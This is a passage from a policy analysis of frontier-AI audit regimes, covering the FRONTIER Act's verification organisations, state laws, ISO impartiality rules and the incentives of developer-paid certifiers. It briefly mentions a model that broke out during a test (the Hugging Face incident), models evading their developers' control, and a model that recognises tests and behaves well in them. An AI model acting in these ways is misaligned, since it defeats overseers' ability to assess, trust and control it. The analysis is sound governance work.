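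The developer would write the framework, subject to minimum requirements that the under secretary would have to set within 180 days of enactment and then review at least once a year. The usefulness of the audits would depend heavily on whether these regulations set real limits or only listed the topics that a framework must cover.

#### Adequacy assessments for very large developers

Very large developers would face the same audits and a continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The assessment would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

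The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in ways not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

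Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. For example, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster costing $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $100 million a year. If it brought its users $5 billion a year in benefits, it would easily pass a simple comparison of expected values. An IVO that gave extra weight to disasters might still fail the model, and the bill does not specify which method to use.

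This standard differs from a fixed ceiling on risk in two ways. It could accept weaker safeguards for a more useful model, even where better safeguards would cost little, because it only requires the benefits to outweigh the harms. It also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them, so gains for paying customers could justify a risk to people who never use the model. Assessors such as METR and SecureBio know how to measure dangerous abilities, but estimating how much a new model will add to medicine or the economy is a different skill, and the developer would probably supply most of the figures.

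The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If new information or new abilities invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report again within seven days. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control of a model. An official who thought that the Hugging Face break-in met this definition could have ordered an assessment, and the IVO would have been entitled to access all reasonably necessary records and staff. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, had to negotiate with OpenAI over seven questions and six days on its premises.

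#### What a bad finding would lead to

After an unfavourable report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or intended to do about each recommendation. The IVO would have seven more days to say whether that was enough, and its opinion would go to the under secretary within 30 days of the original report. If the IVO still thought the safeguards inadequate, the bill itself would not require the developer to stop using or selling the model. It leaves the "circumstances mandating corrective action" to regulations, and does not make clear whether the developer or the IVO would have to act.

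The penalties are uneven as a result. A large developer that broke its own framework would violate the statute and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A very large developer could face the same penalty for denying its IVO access or failing to respond to a report. But the bill attaches no penalty to an IVO's finding that mitigation is inadequate. A developer's lawyers might well advise it to promise less in its framework and accept a critical report. The minimum requirements for frameworks would limit this strategy only if they were demanding.

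The bill would provide stronger powers for *imminent* catastrophic risks. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, first by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then by a renewable final order lasting 90 days. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day and, if wilful, imprisonment. This procedure would be the only one by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another statute expressly referred to it.

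The bill provides little between a report that nobody has to act on and an emergency order. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, says this is the main thing to improve. It wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps early, not "only once a catastrophe is imminent".

#### How long it would take

If Congress passed the bill unchanged and the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the regulations on frameworks and licensing would be due by 28 August. Existing large developers would have to publish frameworks and retain compliance auditors by 1 March 2028. Because these two deadlines coincide, the first auditor might have little conduct under the new framework to examine. The duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the first licence went to an IVO with room for clients. If that licence were issued at the beginning of 2028, the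 first adequacy report might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

#### The dispute over state law

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Illinois audits would clearly be at risk. The word "new" could be read to spare existing laws, but Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 have a better chance of surviving, because SB 813 places no obligation on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors.

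*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued for a harmonised national standard because differing state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses. The argument is weaker for audits of frontier developers, since the state laws and the bill apply audits only to big companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows in its comparison with state laws. The July text of the FRONTIER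 Act sets no end date for its own ban, so Fiefia's objection applies more strongly to that version.

CCIA also estimates that overriding state law would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), nearly all of this is tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. The estimate has little to do with the cost of an audit.

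#### The bill's fate

By 9 September the bill had been introduced and referred to two committees, and LegiScan listed no further action. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Then the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, leaving Trahan with less reason to accept the July compromise. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill. It would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, expand independent verification, and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would fill the gap Fathom had pointed out. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

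*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. H.R. 9925 itself will lapse if it has not passed before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

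Trahan's version would start with more support but would still be hard to pass. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and a Republican president could veto the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. Audits may not be the main obstacle. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

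Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and that he too wants states to be free to go further.

### The White House Accord

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies voluntarily agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator. A company that backs out would break a public promise but would not break the law. The accord's advantage is that the companies could start at once, while Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away.

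The choice between an auditor and an evaluator matters. A company could avoid any check on whether it had kept its promises by hiring an evaluator to test a model's abilities, and still claim to have met the commitment. METR's terms at Anthropic already go further than this commitment.

### Rival designs

The IVO model resembles "regulatory markets", an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under it, a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators work out the detailed rules themselves, whereas an ISO certifier applies a scheme's existing requirements. They compete for clients, and the government checks whether they achieve the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules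 for AI, and that competition would give private regulators a reason to invent better ones.

Fathom makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Fathom therefore wants Congress to set the goal and let licensed verifiers compete over how to test for it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. Competition could improve the tests if clients wanted better ones, but a developer choosing its own assessor may prefer an easy assessment. The rigour of the tests would then depend on the licensing authority.

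*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, puts more weight on how much an audit can establish and defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Stating the level would let readers tell a brief inspection from a deep one, which they cannot do from the words "independently audited" alone. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act uses such a scale.

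Other proposals would have the government do the assessment itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed a government review. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act, as described by Broadband Breakfast, would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. A public reviewer does not need a developer's fees, can hold security clearances, and answers to elected officials. Those officials could also pressure it, for example to approve a domestic company's model quickly. It would also have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as METR, Apollo and the developers, usually at lower pay.

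Government powers can also fail to cover the intended incidents if the definitions are wrong. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

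## What impartiality requires of a certifier

Illinois will require independent auditors starting in 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry as a whole. Certifiers in other industries must meet a broader requirement, impartiality, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines as the presence of objectivity. Under the standard, certifiers should also be seen to be impartial. If people who rely on a certificate learn that the certifier owns shares in its client, they have good reason to discount the certificate, even if the shares did not affect the certifier's decision.

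An assessor is independent if it has no ties to the party under assessment and is not under that party's control. It is objective if its judgements follow the evidence, and competent if it can understand that evidence. Suppose a developer asks four people whether its safeguards would stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

A developer's head of biosecurity who tests its safeguards and reports that they fail is objective but not independent. If she had reported that they worked, outsiders could not have told whether to believe her. A retired virologist with no ties to any AI company is independent, but he is not objective if he has argued for years that chatbots cannot help with weapons and explains away every bad result. A retired judge with no ties and no opinion on the matter is impartial, but she is not competent if she fails to notice that the test software kept crashing and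 recorded each crash as a refusal by the model. The engineer who designed the safeguards is competent because he knows better than anyone where they are weak, but he is not impartial, since a bad result would reflect on his own work.

Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the head of biosecurity and the engineer, but not the virologist or the judge. A certifier therefore also needs rules on competence and a second person to check the first reviewer's reasoning.

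### Five threats to impartiality

ISO/IEC 17021-1 names four threats to a certifier's impartiality: self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation. The accountancy profession's international code of ethics adds advocacy.

- *Self-interest* arises when the assessor stands to gain or lose by the result, for example through fees, shares or the hope of a job with the developer.
- *Self-review* means judging one's own work, such as a test that the assessor designed for the developer.
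- *Familiarity* is excessive trust in people the assessor knows well. After six months of lunches with a developer's safety staff, an evaluator may accept an explanation where a stranger would have asked for the records.
- *Intimidation* is pressure on the assessor, such as the threat of a lawsuit or of replacement by someone more accommodating. Nobody has to utter the threat if the assessor knows that the developer decides whom to invite next time.
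- *Advocacy* means promoting a position so actively that neutrality becomes hard. An assessor that lobbies for a developer's preferred bill has this problem, and so does one that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

One arrangement can create several threats to impartiality. An evaluator who works in a developer's offices for a year, helps repair its tests and hopes for a permanent job there faces at least three. The remedy depends on the threat. Disclosure lets readers allow for a financial interest, but it does little about familiarity, because people seldom notice that they have become less suspicious. Sending a different team next time works better against familiarity.

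### How the ISO standards deal with the threats

The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* from the International Accreditation Service in the United States goes through the rules for product certifiers clause by clause. Clause 4.2 requires a certifier to look for risks to its impartiality on an ongoing basis, including risks from its staff's relationships. A relationship does not always create a risk, but when it does, the certifier must be able to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises that risk. For instance, if one of its test engineers married a developer's finance director, the certifier could move the engineer to another client.

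A certifier may not take on certain roles, however well it manages the risk. It may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain a product it certifies, or offer its clients consultancy, which the standard defines as taking part in any of those activities. A certifier that had helped design a model's safeguards against biological misuse could not certify that model. The ban extends to companies under the certifier's control. A related company outside the certifier's control may do such work, but that company's staff must stay out of the certifier's management, reviews and decisions. The certifier also may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.

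A cooling-off period is the time that must pass before someone who has worked for a client may judge it. ISO/IEC 17065 lets each certifier set this period for staff who advised on a product and would later review it or decide on its certification. It sets a minimum only for resolving complaints and appeals, where the client's former employees and consultants must wait two years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is stricter about advice on management systems and treats two years as the minimum before a former consultant may take part in any certification work for that client.

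Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 17065 requires a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality", usually a committee. The committee advises on the certifier's policies and on any tendency to let commercial considerations interfere with impartial certification. No single interest may predominate on it, and the certifier's own personnel count as one interest. For frontier AI, a balanced committee might include developers, insurers, biosecurity specialists and consumer groups. If top management ignores its advice, the committee may take independent action, such as informing the accreditation body or public authorities. It must still keep clients' information confidential, so it could warn the accreditation body that the certifier was ignoring a risk but could not publish a developer's records to prove it. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 is more flexible, requiring balanced consultation with interested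 parties and mentioning a committee as one way to do this.

Clauses 7.5 and 7.6 require at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review its results, and someone who took no part in it to make the certification decision. IAS notes that the same person may review and decide, so the minimum is two people. This is a good defence against familiarity, because an evaluator who has come to like a developer's staff has to convince a colleague who has never met them. It is weaker against self-interest, since the client's fees may pay both salaries.

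### Rules for assessors of AI

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) widens the ban on consultancy for certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. They may not advise their clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They could not, for example, serve as a client's external data protection officer. The published edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) keeps a clause on conflicts of interest under the same clause number.

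Under the draft, certifiers may teach public courses if they stick to generic, publicly available information. They may visit a client before an audit to settle the audit's scope and find out whether the client is ready, but they may not use the visit as a rehearsal that produces advice or shortens the audit. They may not carry out a client's internal audits, and the draft expressly forbids evading this ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". During an audit, a certifier may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. An auditor could therefore tell a developer that nobody checks whether its monitoring system works, but not which monitoring system to buy.

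Evaluators of frontier models have started to write rules for themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for their work. SecureBio, a member of the network that assesses biological risks, says it helped develop the standard, AEF-1, and has adopted it. It follows the standard and some rules of its own in every model assessment to keep its work independent and transparent. It has also published reports separately from developers, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to do so again when it considers this necessary and helpful.

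AEF-1 comes from people who know where assessments of AI models go wrong, an advantage over a general standard. But SecureBio's account of how it meets AEF-1 is a first-party declaration, and evaluators are supposed to remove the need to rely on such declarations from developers. By contrast, accreditation bodies can check certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006.

In Europe, the meaning of independence is still under discussion. In June 2026, almost a year after the EU's Code of Practice appeared, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that the code's external evaluators should have (*Call for participants*, 2026).

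### Conflict rules in the American laws and bills

The table compares the main clauses. AB 1405 and SB 813 are California laws that are not yet fully in operation, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill.

| Question | ISO/IEC 17065 | AB 1405 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from whom? | Any source of commercial, financial or other pressure | The audited company | The assessed company and its affiliates | The audited developer, for compliance auditors; the AI industry, for IVOs |
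| May it assess its own work? | No, and it may not offer clients consultancy | No, if it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated that work | No specific rule | Left to regulations |
| Former employees of the client | Must declare the link; two-year wait before deciding complaints and appeals | 12-month wait if they had a material role in the subject of the audit | No specific period | Left to regulations, for IVOs |
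| Later jobs with the client | Staff must reveal any possible conflict | No seeking or accepting a job during the audit | No specific rule | Left to regulations, for IVOs |
| Payment by the client | Allowed; the certifier must describe its sources of finance on request | Reasonable pay allowed | Market rates, never tied to results | Allowed for compliance auditors, never tied to results |
| Separate decision-maker | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required by the bill itself |
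| Outside impartiality committee | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required by the bill itself |

AB 1405 has the most precise rules on individual auditors. Under the text given by CalMatters, an engineer who ran a developer's biosecurity tests until March 2029 could not join an audit of those tests until March 2030. A former colleague from an unrelated department could join immediately, unless some other tie would reasonably be expected to impair the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. In the enacted law, that restriction applies only while the person is taking part in the audit, so an auditor can apply to the developer as soon as their work on it ends. This makes auditors easier to recruit, but gives them a reason to make a good impression on a future employer.

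The law deems licensed accountants and their firms to meet all of these standards if they follow their own profession's, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). That code has detailed rules on independence, so the exemption avoids duplication without being lenient. But the standards that accountants are deemed to meet include the duty to comply with any further independence rules the state agency adopts. If the agency later wrote a rule specifically about AI, such as a limit on free computing credits, accounting firms might not have to follow it.

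Under AB 1405, an auditor also may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the authorities, or retaliate against them for doing so. A junior analyst whose manager deleted an awkward finding to please a client could therefore report the deletion. This is a useful check because outsiders rarely see how a draft changed.

As enacted, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) directs the agency, when it designates IVOs, to consider whether an IVO depends on the assessed company for its operations or management and whether the company controls its conclusions. Every year, an IVO must report changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. No rule like ISO's would stop AI companies' engineers from outnumbering safety experts on the working groups that help write the criteria.

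The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies different tests to its two kinds of assessor, compliance auditors and IVOs. A compliance auditor and the developer that hires it would not be allowed to have a financial interest in each other. The auditor's report would have to list the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to demonstrate independence from "the artificial intelligence industry" and could lose the licence if a material change compromised that independence. The IVO's lead officer would also have to certify in each report that the IVO was free from conflicts.

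The bill does not define the industry or independence from it, and leaves the details to the under secretary. A test of independence from the whole industry, rather than only from the client, has the advantage of clearly covering an assessor that owns shares in the client's rival and would profit from a harsh report. The test cannot require complete financial independence, however, because very large developers would hire the IVOs. Regulations might exclude anyone with other income from AI companies, or only organisations that such companies own or run.

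Illinois SB 315 calls for independent auditors. When developers choose their auditors for 2028, it will start to matter whether this requirement excludes, for example, a firm that sells the developer other services.

The American texts and ISO/IEC 42006 also differ on whether a certifier should recommend fixes. The final draft of the standard forbids a certifier to recommend specific solutions. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe measures that would address each deficiency, where appropriate. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs recommend corrective actions, judge the developer's response, and assess the improved safeguards again within six months. In that second assessment, an IVO would partly be reviewing its own advice. If it had recommended a monitoring system that didn't work, reporting the failure would mean admitting its own mistake. Lawmakers have an understandable reason to accept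 that risk, because a report that only lists faults may leave a dangerous one in place. A second IVO could check the repairs, and the bill would let the under secretary order an extra assessment for that purpose.

### Four hard cases

#### Free access to models

An evaluator that takes no fee may still receive free use of the developer's models. Some of this access is like a financial auditor's free access to a client's accounts, which isn't a gift. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU code calls on developers to give external evaluators free access to test models that could pose systemic risks.

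Credits become a problem when the evaluator can use them for other work, because they then save it money and give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. This incentive is stronger for smaller evaluators. The free access in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 1% of what METR said it had raised in six months. The same amount would be 40% of the yearly budget of a laboratory that runs on $1 million.

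ISO/IEC 17065 would require the evaluator to treat the credits as a possible risk to its impartiality and show how it dealt with them. AB 1405 would probably allow them as reasonable compensation if they were in proportion to the audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to report its funding sources, but the regulations would have to specify whether credits count as funding. A contract could reduce the risk by limiting the credits to the assessment, fixing the amount beforehand and guaranteeing access until the report is finished.

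#### Former employees of the developer

If half of an evaluator's team used to work for the developer, those members know where the records are and which official procedures staff ignore in practice. But they may also trust old friends, bear a grudge, or be judging tests they wrote themselves.

AB 1405's 12-month rule would keep some former employees of AI companies off the audit for a while. It has no specific provision on shares, which former employees often still hold. That interest remains after a year, and may grow if the company's value rises. The law's general ban on interests that impair impartiality should cover a large holding. The FRONTIER Act's rule for compliance auditors covers financial interests between the developer and the auditing firm. It does not expressly bar an individual team member from owning shares, though the audit report would have to disclose the conflict.

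ISO/IEC 17065 requires the staff concerned to declare their past employment but leaves the certifier to decide what to do about it. A sensible certifier would require this team to sell their shares, keep them away from their own past work, and give the certification decision to someone who had never worked for the developer.

#### Safety research for sale

An evaluator may also sell safety research to the developer. If that research shaped the safeguards the evaluator now has to judge, every set of rules that covers this weighs against letting it do so. ISO/IEC 17065 treats taking part in the design as consultancy, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own work.

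Impartiality is harder to judge when an evaluator also does unrelated research for the company it audits. One part of the company might hire it to study how models represent language, while another hires it to audit cybersecurity. AB 1405's rule on self-review would not apply, so impartiality would depend on whether the research contract is large enough to impair the auditor's judgement. The ISO/IEC 42006 draft might still forbid the arrangement if the research included specific advice on the client's AI systems.

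Moving the research into a sister company helps under ISO/IEC 17065 only if the certifier does not control that company and the two keep their staff apart as the standard requires. Even then, their common owner could lose a profitable client over an unfavorable report, as Accenture could with Anthropic. Publishing the research publicly, without payment from the developer, would remove most of the conflict but also the income.

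#### Donors with shares in a developer

A nonprofit evaluator that takes no money from developers still has an indirect conflict of interest if its largest donor owns shares in one. The usual rules deal with this poorly. The FRONTIER Act's rule for compliance auditors would probably not apply, because the evaluator has no financial interest in the developer. AB 1405 covers "other" relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but it does not require auditors to list their donors when they register.

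ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers to let any financial pressure compromise their impartiality, and it requires them to tell anyone who asks how they obtain financial support. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act also provide for independent verification organizations (IVOs) to disclose their funding. Disclosure to a regulator is of limited use to readers of a certifier's report, who need to know who funds the certifier when they decide how much to trust the report.

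How much a donor gives and how much of its wealth is in one AI developer matter more than whether it owns any shares in such companies. Banning every donor that owns some would go too far, because it would exclude almost any foundation with a broad stock-market fund. A donor that supplies 5% of an evaluator's budget and owns a little of everything has hardly any influence over a finding. But a donor that supplies 60%, and whose fortune consists mainly of one developer's shares, could force the evaluator to close by leaving, and would profit if it were lenient to that developer or severe with a competitor. An evaluator with a donor like this should not assess either company, even if the donor has never asked about its work.

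An evaluator that turns away a conflicted donor may become more dependent on developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that philanthropy has helped fill the gap in funding for assessments so far, but calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

### Whether strict rules would leave enough assessors

Every rule that excludes an assessor shrinks an already small pool of them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but young, and Fortune identifies the difficulty of finding enough qualified auditors as an obstacle to a system of audits. The people who understand how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models learned much of what they know by working for one.

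Cooling-off periods weaken people's loyalty to a former employer, but they also make their knowledge less useful, and this loss is greater in AI than in slower industries. A boiler inspector who left a manufacturer two years ago still knows its boilers, whereas an AI researcher who has been away from a developer that long has missed several generations of models and the tools used to test them.

Rules meant to make certifiers more reliable can also favour large firms. The ISO/IEC 42006 draft requires insurance or an equivalent arrangement in proportion to the client's turnover. A small nonprofit could struggle to get enough cover to certify a developer with billions of dollars in revenue. A large consultancy could get it more easily, but is more likely to sell the same developer other products or services.

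Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage of IVOs could prevent assessments altogether, because the duty to hire one would begin only after the under secretary had licensed an IVO with room for clients. If the independence test were so strict that nobody passed, the duty would never begin. The bill would help Congress notice such a shortage by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the industry.

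A lenient rule also has drawbacks, though they are harder to see. An assessment by a firm with a conflict of interest can be worse than none if it persuades regulators, insurers or customers to stop asking questions. And if such firms are allowed to do assessments from the start, nobody has much reason to build organisations without those conflicts.

The shortage would ease if the strictest rules applied to the certification decision and somewhat looser ones to the collection of evidence. ISO/IEC 17065 already does something similar by letting a certifier use test results from a laboratory that is not independent, even the client's own, if the certifier manages the work so as to give confidence in the results and keeps records that justify that confidence. A developer's former employee could then explain how the company's monitoring system works and suggest where to look, while someone without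 ties to the company chose the tests and made the decision. The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for this, because an IVO's subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest requirements as the IVO itself.

The division of labour works only if the decision-maker understands enough to disagree with the expert. A retired judge who accepts whatever the former employee tells her provides little independent check. The ISO/IEC 42006 draft therefore requires certifiers to set standards of AI knowledge for the people who review audits and make decisions, as well as for the auditors. It allows a group to combine the necessary skills, so a certifier would not have to find one person with expertise in biosecurity, machine learning and auditing who has never worked for a developer. The certifier would still need at least a few people who can follow the technical argument and have no stake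 in the decision, and developers compete to hire such people.

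## Who chooses, pays and sanctions the certifier

Conflict-of-interest rules can keep a developer's shareholders and recent employees off an assessment, but in most schemes the developer still chooses and pays the organisation that does it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require very large developers to use a licensed IVO but let them choose which one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose is the main flaw in the IVO model, because it gives the IVO a financial reason to lower its standards.

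### Why a paid certifier might be lenient

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer would rather have a favourable finding than an accurate one.
2. It can find out which certifier is likely to give it a favourable finding.
3. A certifier that refuses a developer can expect to lose its business.
4. The certifier stands to lose more by refusing a developer than by wrongly passing one.

If all four are true, a certifier that wants to survive will be lenient. Each is true only to some extent.

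Developers often want accurate findings, since a catastrophe could ruin them too, but they can learn about a weakness in private and still want a favourable public report. Outside pressure for strictness depends on who would bear the damage. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl points out that people who buy buildings want strict fire codes because they don't want their buildings to burn down. An AI company's customers would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, so some may prefer a lenient certifier.

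A developer should be able to find a lenient certifier fairly easily, because the field is small and developers and assessors know one another. An applicant for an IVO licence would also have to describe its benchmarks and methods to the under secretary, and a developer could ask to see that description before signing a contract.

The fear of losing business already affects some evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears from them, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR is a counterexample, since Anthropic gave it employee-level access months after METR's critical review. But METR does not depend on developers' fees, so its experience is weak evidence about a firm that does. The risk also depends on the number of clients, since a certifier with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves.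 However, if only two IVOs have room for new clients, a developer legally required to hire one cannot easily leave its certifier.

Lawmakers have the most influence over the fourth premise. They can write rules under which a certifier could lose its licence or be sued for passing a developer it should have failed. Without such rules, the certifier may never face consequences for its mistake, because even an unsafe developer can go for years without a catastrophe.

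The argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Psychologists have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try. And if developers choose their certifiers, those whose methods happen to be lenient will get more work.

### Opinion shopping

An unsafe developer can also get certified through an honest mistake, by applying to one certifier after another until one passes it. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe developer 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* certifiers passes the developer is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one certifier, 27% for three and 41% for five.

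Real certifiers would make correlated errors because they would use some of the same benchmarks, hire people with the same training and rely on the same records from the developer. The table shows how much this correlation matters.

| Certifiers tried | Independent errors | Half of wrongful passes due to a shared blind spot | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
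| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |

The middle column assumes a 5% chance that the developer has a weakness no certifier can detect, such as a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. When there is no such weakness, each certifier errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so each certifier's overall error rate is still 10%. If all certifiers make identical errors, a developer that fails with one will fail with all of them and has no reason to try another certifier.

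When certifiers tend to make the same errors, a developer gains less from shopping around for one that will pass it, but a regulator also gains less from a second opinion. If each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe developer 10% of the time and a regulator requires two to agree, the developer would get through 1% of the time if their errors were independent and 10% of the time if they were identical. Using a variety of methods makes errors less correlated, which helps regulators that order a second assessment as well as developers that are free to seek one.

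Developers gain even more if they know which certifier is the most lenient. Suppose four certifiers wrongly pass 5% of unsafe developers and a fifth passes 30%. The average is still 10%, but an unsafe developer that goes straight to the fifth has a 30% chance of passing on its first try.

The FRONTIER Act would make a bad result hard to hide, because the IVO would have to send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. But the developer could still compare IVOs before hiring one, and nothing in the bill's section on IVOs would stop it from replacing an IVO after a critical report. Publishing refusals would make such a switch easier to notice.

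### Evidence from other markets

#### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories hired and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a system with four changes:

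- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually too little to cover the cost of taking and analysing the samples.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
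- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

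Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system probably didn't just attract more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't isolate the effect of each. However, reported pollution rose when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

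This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are hired, paid and checked. How well the remedy would work for AI depends on the task. A second IVO can re-run a benchmark, just as a second laboratory can re-measure a factory's smoke. But if two IVOs disagree about whether a developer's framework is adequate, both may be honest. The factories also cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas the FRONTIER Act attaches no penalty to an IVO's finding that safeguards are inadequate. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign. A lottery among two or three IVOs would be easy to predict and might repeatedly produce the same match.

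#### Vehicle-emissions tests in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a loyal customer could bring in thousands of dollars a year in repairs.

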